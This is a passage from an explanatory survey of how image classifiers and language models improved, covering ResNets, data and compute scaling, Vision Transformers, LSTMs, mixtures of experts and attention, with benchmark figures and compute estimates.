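In a deep network, signals pass through many layers of multiplication and can grow or shrink enormously, as can the values calculated in the backward pass. Simonyan and Zisserman found that bad starting weights could stall training, so they trained an 11-layer network first and copied some of its layers into the deeper networks. They later found that a better rule for choosing random starting weights made this unnecessary.

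Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, keeps a network's signals in a steady range during training. For each channel, it calculates the mean and standard deviation over the current batch, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another, so the network can still adjust the scale. This usually lets training take larger steps. Hernandez and Brown, for example, started most networks that had batch normalisation at a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for GoogLeNet and VGG.

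An Inception network with batch normalisation reached a top-5 error of 5.8% alone and 4.8% in an ensemble, about two points better than GoogLeNet. Some of this gain came from other changes to the network's design. A Microsoft network from the same year used carefully chosen starting weights instead and did about as well, with 5.7% alone and 4.9% in an ensemble. Batch normalisation was therefore a useful way to train networks of this depth, but not the only one.

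### Residual connections

Even with batch normalisation, adding layers eventually made networks worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) call this the degradation problem. They trained two "plain" networks, which simply stack layers, and found a top-1 error of 27.9% with 18 layers and 28.5% with 34. The deeper network also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause.

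The 34-layer network's higher training error is surprising because it can represent everything the 18-layer network can. It could copy the 18 layers and have the other 16 pass their input on unchanged, which would give the same training error. So a solution at least that good exists, but training did not find it. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing signals were an unlikely cause, because batch normalisation kept signals from vanishing in both the forward and backward passes. Training for three times as many steps did not help. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but did not establish why.

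Their remedy was to add the input of every few layers to the output of those layers. If x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute, the block's output is:

y = F(x) + x

The direct path for x is called a skip connection or residual connection. The layers only have to learn F(x), the difference between the desired output and the input. If the input should pass through unchanged, training can push the parameters in F towards zero. In a plain network, the layers would have to learn to reproduce their input exactly, which is much harder.

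With skip connections, the 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 25.0%, 3.5 points lower than the plain version, and its training error was also lower. The two networks had the same number of parameters and used almost exactly the same compute. At 18 layers, the connections made hardly any difference to the final error, although training converged faster. This is good evidence that skip connections solve a problem specific to deep networks.

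To add layers while keeping computation manageable, Kaiming He and colleagues used a "bottleneck" block. As in Inception, a 1×1 layer first reduces the number of channels. A 3×3 layer then works on the reduced version, and another 1×1 layer restores the original number. With 10 crops per image, top-5 error fell from 6.7% at 50 layers to 6.1% at 101 and 5.7% at 152. Even the 152-layer network uses fewer operations per image than VGG.

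Adding more layers did not always improve accuracy. With skip connections, a 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty on a much smaller dataset of 50,000 training images, but its test error was 7.9%, compared with 6.4% for a 110-layer network. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute the higher error to overfitting, as the network was too large for the dataset.

Networks could also reach this accuracy without residual connections. Inception-v3, which has none, performed about as well as the 2015 winner, according to *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (Szegedy, Ioffe and Alemi, 2016). However, Epoch AI lists 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP for Inception-v3, ten times its figure for ResNet-152. The same paper tested bigger and wider versions of a network that combined Inception with residual connections and found very similar accuracy.

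### From ResNet to SENet

By 2016, the leading entries were almost tied. Trimps-Soushen won with an error of 2.991%, ahead of ResNeXt with 3.031%, a difference of about 40 images out of 100,000. Both were ensembles. The best entry described as a single model had an error of 3.6%, about the same as the previous year's winning ensemble.

ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet that divides the 3×3 filters in each block into groups, each applied to only some of the channels. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) compares the two designs when trained in the same way. At 50 layers, ResNeXt had a top-5 error of 5.9%, compared with 7.5% for ResNet, and used 10% more operations.

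SENet, the 2017 winner, adds a small block to an existing network so that channels useful for a particular image can have more influence. The block averages each channel over all positions to get one number per channel. Two small fully connected layers turn these numbers into weights between 0 and 1, and the block multiplies each channel by its weight.

Adding these blocks to a 50-layer ResNet lowered top-5 error from 7.5% to 6.6%, close to the 6.5% of a 101-layer ResNet that needs twice as many operations. The blocks increased the number of operations by only 0.26%, but they increased the number of parameters and the time per training step by about 10% each.

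Better training brought a gain of similar size. In separate experiments, Hu and colleagues trained for about 300 epochs instead of 100 and used slightly softened labels. The 50-layer ResNet then reached 6.6% error without the new blocks, and adding them lowered it only to 6.0%. Part of a new architecture's apparent advantage can therefore disappear when the older one gets more compute and a better training method.

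### Compute, size and depth

ResNet-152 took about 21 times as much compute to train as AlexNet but had about the same number of parameters. Most of the extra compute went into more operations per image, because later networks applied more layers of small filters.

VGG is the clearest case of gains from scaling up a conventional design. It used about 25 times as much compute as AlexNet and had less than half the single-network error. But extra layers had stopped reducing error by the time VGG reached 19, and He and colleagues' experiments with plain networks showed that adding more could increase it.

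Later designs were more accurate with similar or smaller amounts of compute. ResNet-152 used slightly less compute than VGG and had a single-network error of 4.5%, compared with 7.0% for VGG. Microsoft's earlier network of 2015 had an error of 5.7% and used 2.4 times as much compute as ResNet-152. A 50-layer ResNet was more accurate than the 16-layer VGG and needed a quarter of the operations per image.

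None of these papers reports training AlexNet's original design with the compute of 2015, so their results can't show how much of the total improvement came from scale and how much from design. Scale and design also depended on each other. A 152-layer network needed far more compute than AlexNet had used, and without skip connections, much of that compute would have gone into layers that made the results worse.

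## What did much larger models and datasets add to image classification after 2017?

The top-1 accuracy of the best single network on ImageNet rose from 82.7% with SENet in 2017 to 88.4% with Noisy Student, a training method Google researchers introduced in late 2019. Larger networks and better training on the original 1.3 million images account for about half of the rise. The rest came from adding hundreds of millions of images from outside ImageNet. A transformer then reached 88.6% in 2020 with less compute. When researchers later trained convolutional networks with newer methods, much of the new architectures' apparent advantage disappeared.

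These figures are for the 50,000 validation images, which most papers have used since 2017, as Tan and Le (2019) note in *EfficientNet*. Tan and Le also sent their predictions to the official test server, and their largest network scored 84.3% on both the validation and test sets.

### More images

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of using a training set much larger than ImageNet's. The training set was JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm labeled the images using web pages and user feedback, and about 20% of the labels were wrong.

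The researchers first trained a 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M (pretraining), then continued training it on ImageNet (fine-tuning). Its top-1 accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained only on ImageNet. About 11% of the validation images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but removing them left the gain almost unchanged.

The paper is best known for finding that performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Sun and colleagues measured this with subsets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, but they tested locating objects in a picture and assigning each pixel to an object, rather than classification. On ImageNet they reported only the gain of 1.7 points, which is small for about 250 times as many images. Four passes through JFT-300M took two months on 50 GPUs, and they based the settings on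 experience with much smaller datasets, so they thought their results underestimated the value of the data.

Facebook researchers went further, pretraining on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images with the hashtags as labels. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, merged hashtags with the same meaning but did little other cleaning. Their models were versions of ResNeXt-101, a 101-layer ResNeXt, with different numbers of channels. A version with 193 million parameters reached 79.6% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone and 84.2% after pretraining on 940 million Instagram images. The largest version, ResNeXt-101 32x48d, has 829 million parameters and reached 85.4% after pretraining. Without the Instagram images, the larger versions did no better than 79.6%.

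Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, and it rose faster for larger networks. The trend weakened between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images. The choice of labels also mattered. When only the final layer was retrained, accuracy was 83.3% with 940 million images and about 1,500 hashtags matched to the ImageNet classes, and 83.6% with 3.5 billion images and 17,000 general hashtags. Wrong labels did surprisingly little harm, since replacing a quarter of the hashtags with random ones lowered accuracy by only about two points.

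### Larger networks on the original images

The ceiling of 79.6% was a limit of that network and training method, not of the ImageNet training set. Later in 2018, *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues) reached 84.4% without outside images. It widened AmoebaNet, a convolutional design found by automated search, to 557 million parameters and used images of 480×480 pixels instead of the more usual 224×224.

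A network of this size did not fit on one chip. GPipe, a software library, splits a network into consecutive groups of layers and puts each group on a different chip. If a batch moved through the chips whole, only one chip would work at a time, so GPipe cuts the batch into small pieces. The first chip can then start on the second piece while the next chip works on the first. GPipe also saves memory by recalculating some intermediate results in the backward pass instead of storing them. In one test, a single accelerator with 8 gigabytes of memory could train an AmoebaNet of at most 82 million parameters, while eight accelerators with GPipe could train one of 1.8 billion. But the 557-million-parameter network was only half a percentage point more accurate than the previous best result without outside data.

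Tan and Le reached about the same accuracy with a far smaller network by growing three dimensions together. These are depth (the number of layers), width (the number of channels) and resolution (the number of pixels along each side of the image). A larger image needs more layers before a filter's view covers a whole object, and more channels to represent finer detail. Their method, compound scaling, multiplies the three dimensions by:

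depth: α^φ, width: β^φ, resolution: γ^φ, where α × β² × γ² ≈ 2

The number φ sets how much extra compute to use. Doubling the depth doubles the number of operations, but doubling the width quadruples it, because every layer then has twice as many input channels and twice as many output channels. Doubling the resolution also quadruples it, because the image grows in both directions. Under the constraint, raising φ by one roughly doubles the total number of operations.

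A small search on the starting network, EfficientNet-B0, gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. For φ = 2, the multipliers are:

depth 1.2² = 1.44, width 1.1² = 1.21, resolution 1.15² ≈ 1.32

The network then has 44% more layers and 21% more channels, and its input images grow from 224 to about 296 pixels a side. The number of operations rises by a factor of 1.44 × 1.21² × 1.32², or about 3.7. Tan and Le tested this case with the multipliers rounded to 1.4, 1.2 and 1.3, and accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.1%. Increasing depth, width or resolution alone, with about the same number of operations, raised accuracy to only 78.9–79.1%.

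Larger values of φ produced a family of networks up to EfficientNet-B7. The table compares four of them with earlier networks of similar accuracy.

| EfficientNet | Top-1 accuracy | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image | Earlier network | Top-1 accuracy | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.1% | 5.3 million | 0.39 billion | ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 26 million | 4.1 billion |
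| B1 | 79.1% | 7.8 million | 0.70 billion | ResNet-152 | 77.8% | 60 million | 11 billion |
| B4 | 82.9% | 19 million | 4.2 billion | SENet | 82.7% | 146 million | 42 billion |
| B7 | 84.3% | 66 million | 37 billion | AmoebaNet with GPipe | 84.3% | 557 million | – |

Compound scaling explains only part of these savings. B0, which has not been scaled, needs about a tenth of the operations of ResNet-50. It came from an automated search for a network that was accurate and needed few operations, and the table leaves out the computation used in that search. When Tan and Le applied compound scaling to ResNet-50, using about four times the operations, accuracy rose to 78.8%, compared with 78.1% from adding depth alone. The EfficientNets were also trained with newer methods than the published ResNets.

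### Growing the network and the dataset together

*Big Transfer (BiT)*, by Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), tested how model size and data interact. They pretrained a 152-layer ResNet with four times the usual width, or 928 million parameters, on three datasets separately. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 81.3% with the 1.3 million ImageNet images, 85.4% with ImageNet-21k (the full collection of 14 million) and 87.5% with JFT-300M.

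Smaller networks gained little from the extra images. An ordinary ResNet-50 could even do worse after pretraining on JFT-300M than on ImageNet-21k, so someone who tested only that network might have concluded that more data did not help. Large networks brought little benefit when pretrained on ImageNet alone.

More data also required longer training. With ImageNet's standard number of training steps, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k gave a worse result than pretraining on ImageNet, and it helped only with three to ten times as many steps. On JFT-300M, one network seemed not to improve over eight GPU-weeks but clearly improved over eight GPU-months. Sun and colleagues had found only a small gain from the same dataset, probably in large part because their network was much smaller and made 4 passes through the images instead of 40.

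Noisy Student used the JFT-300M images without their labels. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the labelled ImageNet images.
2. Use the teacher to predict labels for the other images, and keep those for which it is fairly confident. This left 81 million different images, or 130 million after copying some to balance the classes.
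3. Train a student network of the same size or larger on both sets, with noise. The noise consists of random changes to the images, dropout and random skipping of layers.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The noise matters because the teacher labels clean images with its whole network, while the student must match those labels with noise added to both its images and its network. In a test with EfficientNet-B5, the method raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%, but only to 84.3% when the student trained on the unlabelled images without noise.

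The final network, EfficientNet-L2, has 480 million parameters and reached 88.4% accuracy after three rounds of training. Trained on ImageNet alone, it scored 85.5%, only half a point more than the much smaller B7. The unlabelled images and the training method together added the other 2.9 points. As with Instagram pretraining and Big Transfer, using a larger network improved accuracy much more when it was also trained on more images.

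### The Vision Transformer

The image classification networks described so far were all convolutional. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied a nearly unchanged language transformer to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers, as a language model does with a token. It adds a learned list of numbers for each patch's position, then uses attention to relate every patch to every other one.

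The next table shows ImageNet accuracy after pretraining on each dataset. ViT-Base has 86 million parameters and ViT-Large has 307 million.

| Pretraining data | Images | Big Transfer's largest ResNet | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 81.3% | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 85.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | 87.5% | 84.2% | 87.1% |

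The transformers did badly on the smallest dataset because their design contains very little information about images. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image, so it combines neighbouring pixels first and can recognise a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. A ViT starts with no information about which patches are next to each other. It has to learn such regularities from examples, and it overfits when there are too few.

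With enough images, the Vision Transformer does learn how the patches of an image are arranged. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position values, and the rows and columns of the grid were visible in these values. The freedom that causes overfitting on small datasets can then help, because some parts of the first layers combined information from across most of the image, which a small filter cannot do.

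A second experiment supports this explanation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs and ResNets on random subsets of JFT-300M, with the same settings throughout. With 9 million images, a small ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar speed, but it did better with 90 million or more.

The largest version, ViT-Huge, has 632 million parameters and reached 88.6%. Its pretraining took 2,500 core-days on Google's third-generation TPU, compared with 9,900 for Big Transfer and 12,300 for Noisy Student. These projects also differed in training schedule and other settings, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on JFT-300M. ViTs needed only a quarter to a half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same average accuracy across five datasets.

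### Diminishing returns

The following table sets top-1 accuracy against training compute, using Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 error | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 59.3% | 40.7% | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| ResNet-152, 2015 | 77.8% | 22.2% | 1.0 × 10^19 | 21 |
| Inception-v3, 2015 | 78.8% | 21.2% | 1.0 × 10^20 | 210 |
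| ResNeXt-101 32x48d, 2018 | 85.4% | 14.6% | 8.7 × 10^21 | 19,000 |
| Noisy Student, 2019 | 88.4% | 11.6% | 2.6 × 10^22 | 55,000 |

The error fell by almost half from AlexNet to ResNet-152, which used 21 times as much compute. It fell by almost half again from ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, which used 2,600 times as much compute as ResNet-152. For each tenfold increase in compute, the error fell by about 14 percentage points in the first period and 3 in the second. The models also differ in design, so the gains are not due to compute alone.

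The last two compute figures are uncertain. Mahajan and colleagues give a rule for the length of training that implies about 2 billion image views for a dataset of 940 million images. With 153 billion multiply-adds per image, their largest network would have used:

153 billion × 2 × 3 × 2 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about a fifth of the listed value. The figure for Noisy Student seems to cover only one of its three training rounds. Xie and colleagues report that training EfficientNet-L2 took six days on 2,048 TPU cores, which gives 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% of the chips' peak speed. The third round used twice as many unlabelled images per step, so all three would have taken about four times as much, or 10^23 FLOP. With both corrections, the last three points of accuracy required over 50 times as much compute, rather than three times as much.

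Returns also diminished within a single architecture. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' controlled comparison, a fourfold increase in compute, from 5.5 × 10^19 to 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, raised a ViT's accuracy by 3.4 points. At a larger scale, an increase of more than fivefold, from 7.8 × 10^20 to 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, raised it by only 1.8 points.

Ambiguous and wrong labels in the benchmark explain part of the slowdown. When Kolesnikov and colleagues showed people the mistakes of their best model, the raters clearly preferred the official label in only 19% of cases. The model's answer differed from the official label on 12.5% of images, so its clear mistakes were about 2.4% of all images.

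### Old architectures with new training methods

New architectures usually arrived with new training methods, and their inventors often compared them with old results for older networks. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) separated the effects of architecture and training, starting from a 200-layer ResNet. Better training raised the network's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% with the architecture and image size fixed. Two small changes to the architecture, one of them the channel-weighting block from SENet, then raised it to 83.4%. Training methods therefore provided almost three quarters of the improvement.

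The new training ran for 350 epochs instead of 90, which took nearly four times as much compute. With the old method, the extra epochs lowered accuracy by half a percentage point because the network overfitted. The old architecture benefited from the extra compute only when training also included techniques against overfitting, such as slightly softened labels and random changes to the images.

The resulting family of ResNets was about as accurate as the EfficientNets and 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on TPUs, even though EfficientNet was the newer architecture and had low operation counts.

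In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) ran a stricter test with ResNet-50, leaving the network unchanged and testing it on 224×224 images, as in the original work. Accuracy was 75.3% with the original training method and 80.4% with their best one. ResNeXt-101, which has more than three times as many parameters, had a published accuracy of 80.9%.

Their best method used 600 epochs, almost seven times as many as the original 90, so some of this gain came from compute. A cheaper version shows how much did not. It used 100 epochs and smaller training images of 160×160 pixels. Since the operations per image fall with the number of pixels, its compute relative to the original was about:

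100/90 × (160/224)² ≈ 0.57

It still reached 78.1%, so just over half of the original compute was enough to get more than half of the total gain. Chance explains almost none of the gain, because 100 runs of one of the new methods, each from a different random starting point, had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points.

Wightman and colleagues also caution that training two architectures the same way does not make a comparison fair, since each may need different settings. One of their methods raised ResNet-152's accuracy from the published 77.8% to 81.8%, and stronger measures against overfitting brought it to 82.4%. Much of SENet's 82.7% in 2017 was therefore due to something other than its architecture, although SENet would probably have improved with newer training too.

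Mahajan and colleagues measured the benefit of Instagram images against a network that reached only 79.6% on ImageNet alone. The benefit would probably have been smaller against a baseline trained with the methods of 2021. Transformers also gained from better training. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports that DeiT-B, which has the same basic design as ViT-Base, reached 83.1% without outside images. ViT-Base had reached 77.9%, so its poor result on ImageNet was partly due to how it was trained.

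*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) tested whether attention was responsible for the success of newer vision transformers. It started from a ResNet and changed the design step by step to resemble Swin, a transformer that processes images at several scales, but used only standard convolutional parts. The resulting model, ConvNeXt, reached 87.8% and competed well with Swin in accuracy and scaling. This shows that convolutions can match attention, but because the study changed the architecture much more than the two ResNet studies did, it doesn't show that the 2015 design was good enough.

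The same held with far more data. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained NFNets, a newer family of convolutional networks, on JFT-4B, a larger successor to JFT-300M. They varied the compute from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's fourth-generation TPU. After fine-tuning, the networks matched the published results of ViTs with similar compute, and the best one reached 90.4%. However, they did not retrain the ViTs, so they could have missed small differences in efficiency.

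The two- to fourfold advantage that Dosovitskiy and colleagues found was therefore over ResNets, not over convolutional networks in general. Combining convolution with attention may still save some compute. According to *CoAtNet*, an NFNet reached 89.2% with JFT-300M, and a network that combined the two came close in half the training time.

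## How did language models improve from recurrent networks to GPT-3?

Perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test of language models, improved from 124.7 for a neural network in 2012 to 20.5 for GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 did this without using the benchmark's training text. Until about 2017, researchers with small datasets made most of their gains by reducing overfitting and tuning existing networks, while those with large datasets gained most from bigger networks. The transformer then made it practical to train one model on many more chips. From 2018, developers changed its design fairly little but increased its size, training text and compute. The models also began to perform tasks that nobody had trained them for.

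### Three datasets

| Dataset | Training words | Vocabulary | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.93 million | 10,000 | News articles in lower case, without punctuation |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 267,735 | 28,475 whole Wikipedia articles |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | about 0.8 billion | 793,471 | News sentences in random order |

An LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, might have 20 million parameters, more than 20 for every training word in Penn Treebank. A network of that size can memorise much of the text, so the main problem is preventing this with regularisation techniques such as dropout. On a corpus almost a thousand times larger, the same network has too few parameters to learn everything useful in the text, so a bigger one does better. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, call overfitting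 the main characteristic of the Penn Treebank task and warn that many ideas that work on small datasets fail on larger ones.

The One Billion Word Benchmark, introduced in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013), consists of shuffled sentences, so a model gains nothing from remembering the previous one. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced WikiText-103 partly to test whether models could use longer contexts. The One Billion Word Benchmark is also made of news from a particular period, and *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) found that models do worse on it the further their training data is from that period.

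### LSTMs and dropout

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. After each word it updates its state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read, and uses the state to predict the next word. In a simple recurrent network, information from early words tends to fade as the updates accumulate. An LSTM adds memory cells that can hold a value for much longer. At each word t, it calculates:

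c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

h(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

Here c is the content of the memory cells, g is the new information, and h is the output. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current input and its previous output. The forget gate f controls how much of the old content stays, the input gate i controls how much new information enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the content reaches the rest of the network. If f stays at 0.9, about 12% of a stored value remains after 20 words, compared with 82% if f stays at 0.99.

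Ordinary dropout worked badly in LSTMs because it damaged the stored information again at every word. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) solved this by applying dropout only to the connections between layers, not to those from one word to the next. Information then passes through dropout the same number of times no matter how long the network stores it.

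The best LSTM without dropout in "Recurrent Neural Network Regularization" (2014) had only 200 units per layer, because larger versions overfitted, and it reached a perplexity of 114.5 on Penn Treebank. Dropout made larger networks useful, lowering perplexity to 82.7 with 650 units per layer and 78.4 with 1,500.

The next table shows how single models improved on Penn Treebank.

| Model | Parameters | Test perplexity |
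|---|---|---|
| Counts of five-word sequences, 2012 | 2 million | 141.2 |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | 6 million | 124.7 |
| LSTM with dropout, 2014 | 66 million | 78.4 |
| Pointer Sentinel-LSTM, 2016 | 21 million | 70.9 |
| Recurrent highway network, 2016 | 23 million | 65.4 |
| Network from an automated search, 2016 | 54 million | 62.4 |
| AWD-LSTM, 2017 | 24 million | 57.3 |
| AWD-LSTM with a cache of recent words, 2017 | 24 million | 52.8 |

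*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) introduced AWD-LSTM, an ordinary three-layer LSTM with a better training method. The method sets a random half of the recurrent weights to zero and keeps them at zero for a whole forward and backward pass. Without this step, perplexity rose from 57.3 to 68.9. The method also averages the parameters over the last part of training. Without averaging, perplexity was 63.7. Enlarging the table of word representations increased the network from 24 million to 43 million parameters but worsened perplexity by about eight points.

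Compute still rose while model size fell. AWD-LSTM trained for 750 epochs, compared with 55 for the large LSTM of 2014. By the 6ND rule, the two runs used about:

6 × 24 million × 0.93 million × 750 ≈ 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP

6 × 66 million × 0.93 million × 55 ≈ 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP

Better regularisation made the extra epochs worthwhile, much as it did for the retrained ResNets. Even so, AWD-LSTM used less than a quarter of AlexNet's compute, so large machines contributed little to the progress on Penn Treebank.

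### New designs or better tuning

Two of the models in the table replaced the LSTM with a more complicated design. The recurrent highway network updates its state several times per word, and an automated search produced the other network. Each beat the published LSTM results of its time. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested whether the designs caused these improvements. They gave all three types of network the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose settings such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout.

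| Design | Best published result, up to 54 million parameters | Retuned, 10 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68.5 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Network from an automated search | 62.4 | 62.7 | 59.7 |

Retuning reversed the order, and an LSTM with 10 million parameters beat the published results of both newer designs, although the best of those results came from a model with five times as many parameters. The LSTM also won on WikiText-2, a smaller version of WikiText-103, with 65.9 against 69.8 for the searched design and 75.6 for the highway network. After repeating runs with different random starting points, Melis and colleagues treated a gap of one point as reliable, and most of these gaps are larger. They suspect that the inventors of the highway network had tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had the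 LSTM.

The experiment doesn't show that all the progress since 2014 came from tuning, because the retuned LSTM also used several newer techniques, two of which mattered a lot. One uses the same table of word representations for input and output, and removing it raised perplexity from 58.3 to 63.2. The other keeps the same dropout pattern from word to word, and removing it raised perplexity to 64.5. Both are algorithmic improvements to regularisation and training rather than a new kind of network. On a third dataset, which consists of single characters, the LSTM and the highway network were practically tied.

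Tuning also costs compute that the usual counts leave out. For one four-layer LSTM, the tuner needed about 1,500 trial runs.

### Larger LSTMs on a larger corpus

Larger models did better on the One Billion Word Benchmark from the start. The best single model in the 2013 paper that introduced the benchmark combined a recurrent network with a model based on word sequences. Its perplexity fell from 58.3 to 54.5 to 51.3 as the recurrent part grew from 256 to 512 to 1,024 units. Each doubling of the units also doubled the training time, which reached 240 hours on 24 processors for the largest model.

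Jozefowicz and colleagues lowered the record for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. The table lists some of their networks.

| Model | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 512 units | 0.82 billion | 54.1 |
| LSTM, 1,024 units | 0.82 billion | 48.2 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units | 0.83 billion | 43.7 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, no dropout | 3.3 billion | 37.9 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, with dropout | 3.3 billion | 32.2 |
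| Two-layer LSTM, 8,192 units | 1.8 billion | 30.6 |
| The same, reading words by their letters | 1.04 billion | 30.0 |

Total parameter counts don't show how much the LSTM grew, because most of the parameters are in the input and output tables. With almost 800,000 words and 512 numbers per word, these tables hold about 0.81 billion parameters. Increasing the LSTM from 512 to 2,048 units barely changed the total but lowered perplexity by ten points. The record perplexity also fell while the total number of parameters dropped from 20 billion to about one billion. The earlier model was larger because it kept a huge table of weights for word sequences.

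Algorithms contributed as well as scale. An LSTM did about five points better than a simple recurrent network of similar size. Dropout improved results by almost six points, so regularisation was useful even with 0.8 billion words of training data. At each training step, the researchers compared the correct word with a sample of 8,192 others instead of calculating a probability for all 800,000 words. This reduced that part of the computation by a factor of about 100. The best results took three weeks on 32 GPUs.

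### Mixtures of experts

A year later, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, separated the number of parameters from the amount of compute. They placed a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers. The layer contains up to thousands of small networks, the experts, and a gating network that chooses a few of them for each word. If E₁ to Eₙ are the experts and G is the list of weights from the gating network, the output for an input x is:

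y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

The gating network gives almost all the experts a weight of zero, and the computer skips them. Without correction, the network tends to choose the same few experts, which then train faster and are chosen even more often. In one test without correction, the busiest expert received almost 18 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8. Adding a term to the loss that penalises uneven use lowered perplexity to about 35.6.

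Increasing the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 lowered perplexity by 24%. This added parameters but almost no computation, because each word still used four experts and about 8 million multiply-adds. The next table compares three larger models with the LSTM of Jozefowicz and colleagues after ten epochs. Compute is the number of GPUs multiplied by their measured speed and the training time.

| Model | Parameters outside the word tables | Test perplexity | Training compute (FLOP) |
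|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.15 billion | 34.7 | 7.4 × 10^18 |
| Mixture of experts, low budget | 4.3 billion | 34.1 | 6.4 × 10^17 |
| Mixture of experts, medium budget | 4.3 billion | 31.3 | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| Mixture of experts, high budget | 4.4 billion | 28.0 | 8.4 × 10^18 |

The low-budget model slightly beat the LSTM with about a twelfth of the compute. The three mixtures have almost the same number of parameters, and among them, 13 times as much compute lowered perplexity by about six points. Parameters and compute therefore each improved performance separately.

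Adding parameters helped more when the network trained on more text. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, the benefit shrank once the expert layer passed one billion parameters. Shazeer and colleagues then trained on 100 billion words of Google News, where perplexity kept falling up to 68 billion parameters. At that size, it was 39% lower than that of an LSTM with similar compute. Perplexity rose again at 137 billion parameters, possibly because each expert processed too few words. This largest network had almost as many parameters as GPT-3 but used a tiny fraction of them for each word.

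### Why attention trains in parallel

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017 for translation. It has no recurrent state. For every position in a text, each attention layer calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents what the position is looking for, and the keys represent what the other positions offer. For position i, the layer compares its query with the key of every position j up to i:

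score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the length of the lists. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In a sentence about a president, the position after "then" can thus draw directly on the name many words earlier. A language model ignores later positions, since it would otherwise see the words it has to predict.

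During training the whole text is already known, so the computer can calculate a transformer layer's queries, keys and values for all positions in one large matrix multiplication, then all the attention scores in another. An LSTM can't do this, because its state at word 1,000 depends on its state at word 999, which depends on the one before it. A transformer's layers still have to run in order, and it has to generate new text one token at a time.

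The mixture-of-experts model used both sequential and parallel calculations. The experts' calculations for each word did not depend on their outputs for earlier words, so Shazeer and colleagues could run them on all the words of a segment in one large batch. They noted that putting the experts inside the recurrent part would prevent this batching.

GPUs are fast only when they have large matrix multiplications to do. Training an LSTM on many texts in parallel makes its multiplications larger, and Jozefowicz and colleagues used 128 at once, but larger batches eventually bring diminishing returns. Each GPT-3 training batch held 3.2 million tokens, in about 1,560 sequences of 2,048. An LSTM would have to process that batch in 2,048 consecutive steps of about 1,560 tokens each, whereas a transformer layer can process all 3.2 million tokens together, which is enough work to keep many chips busy.

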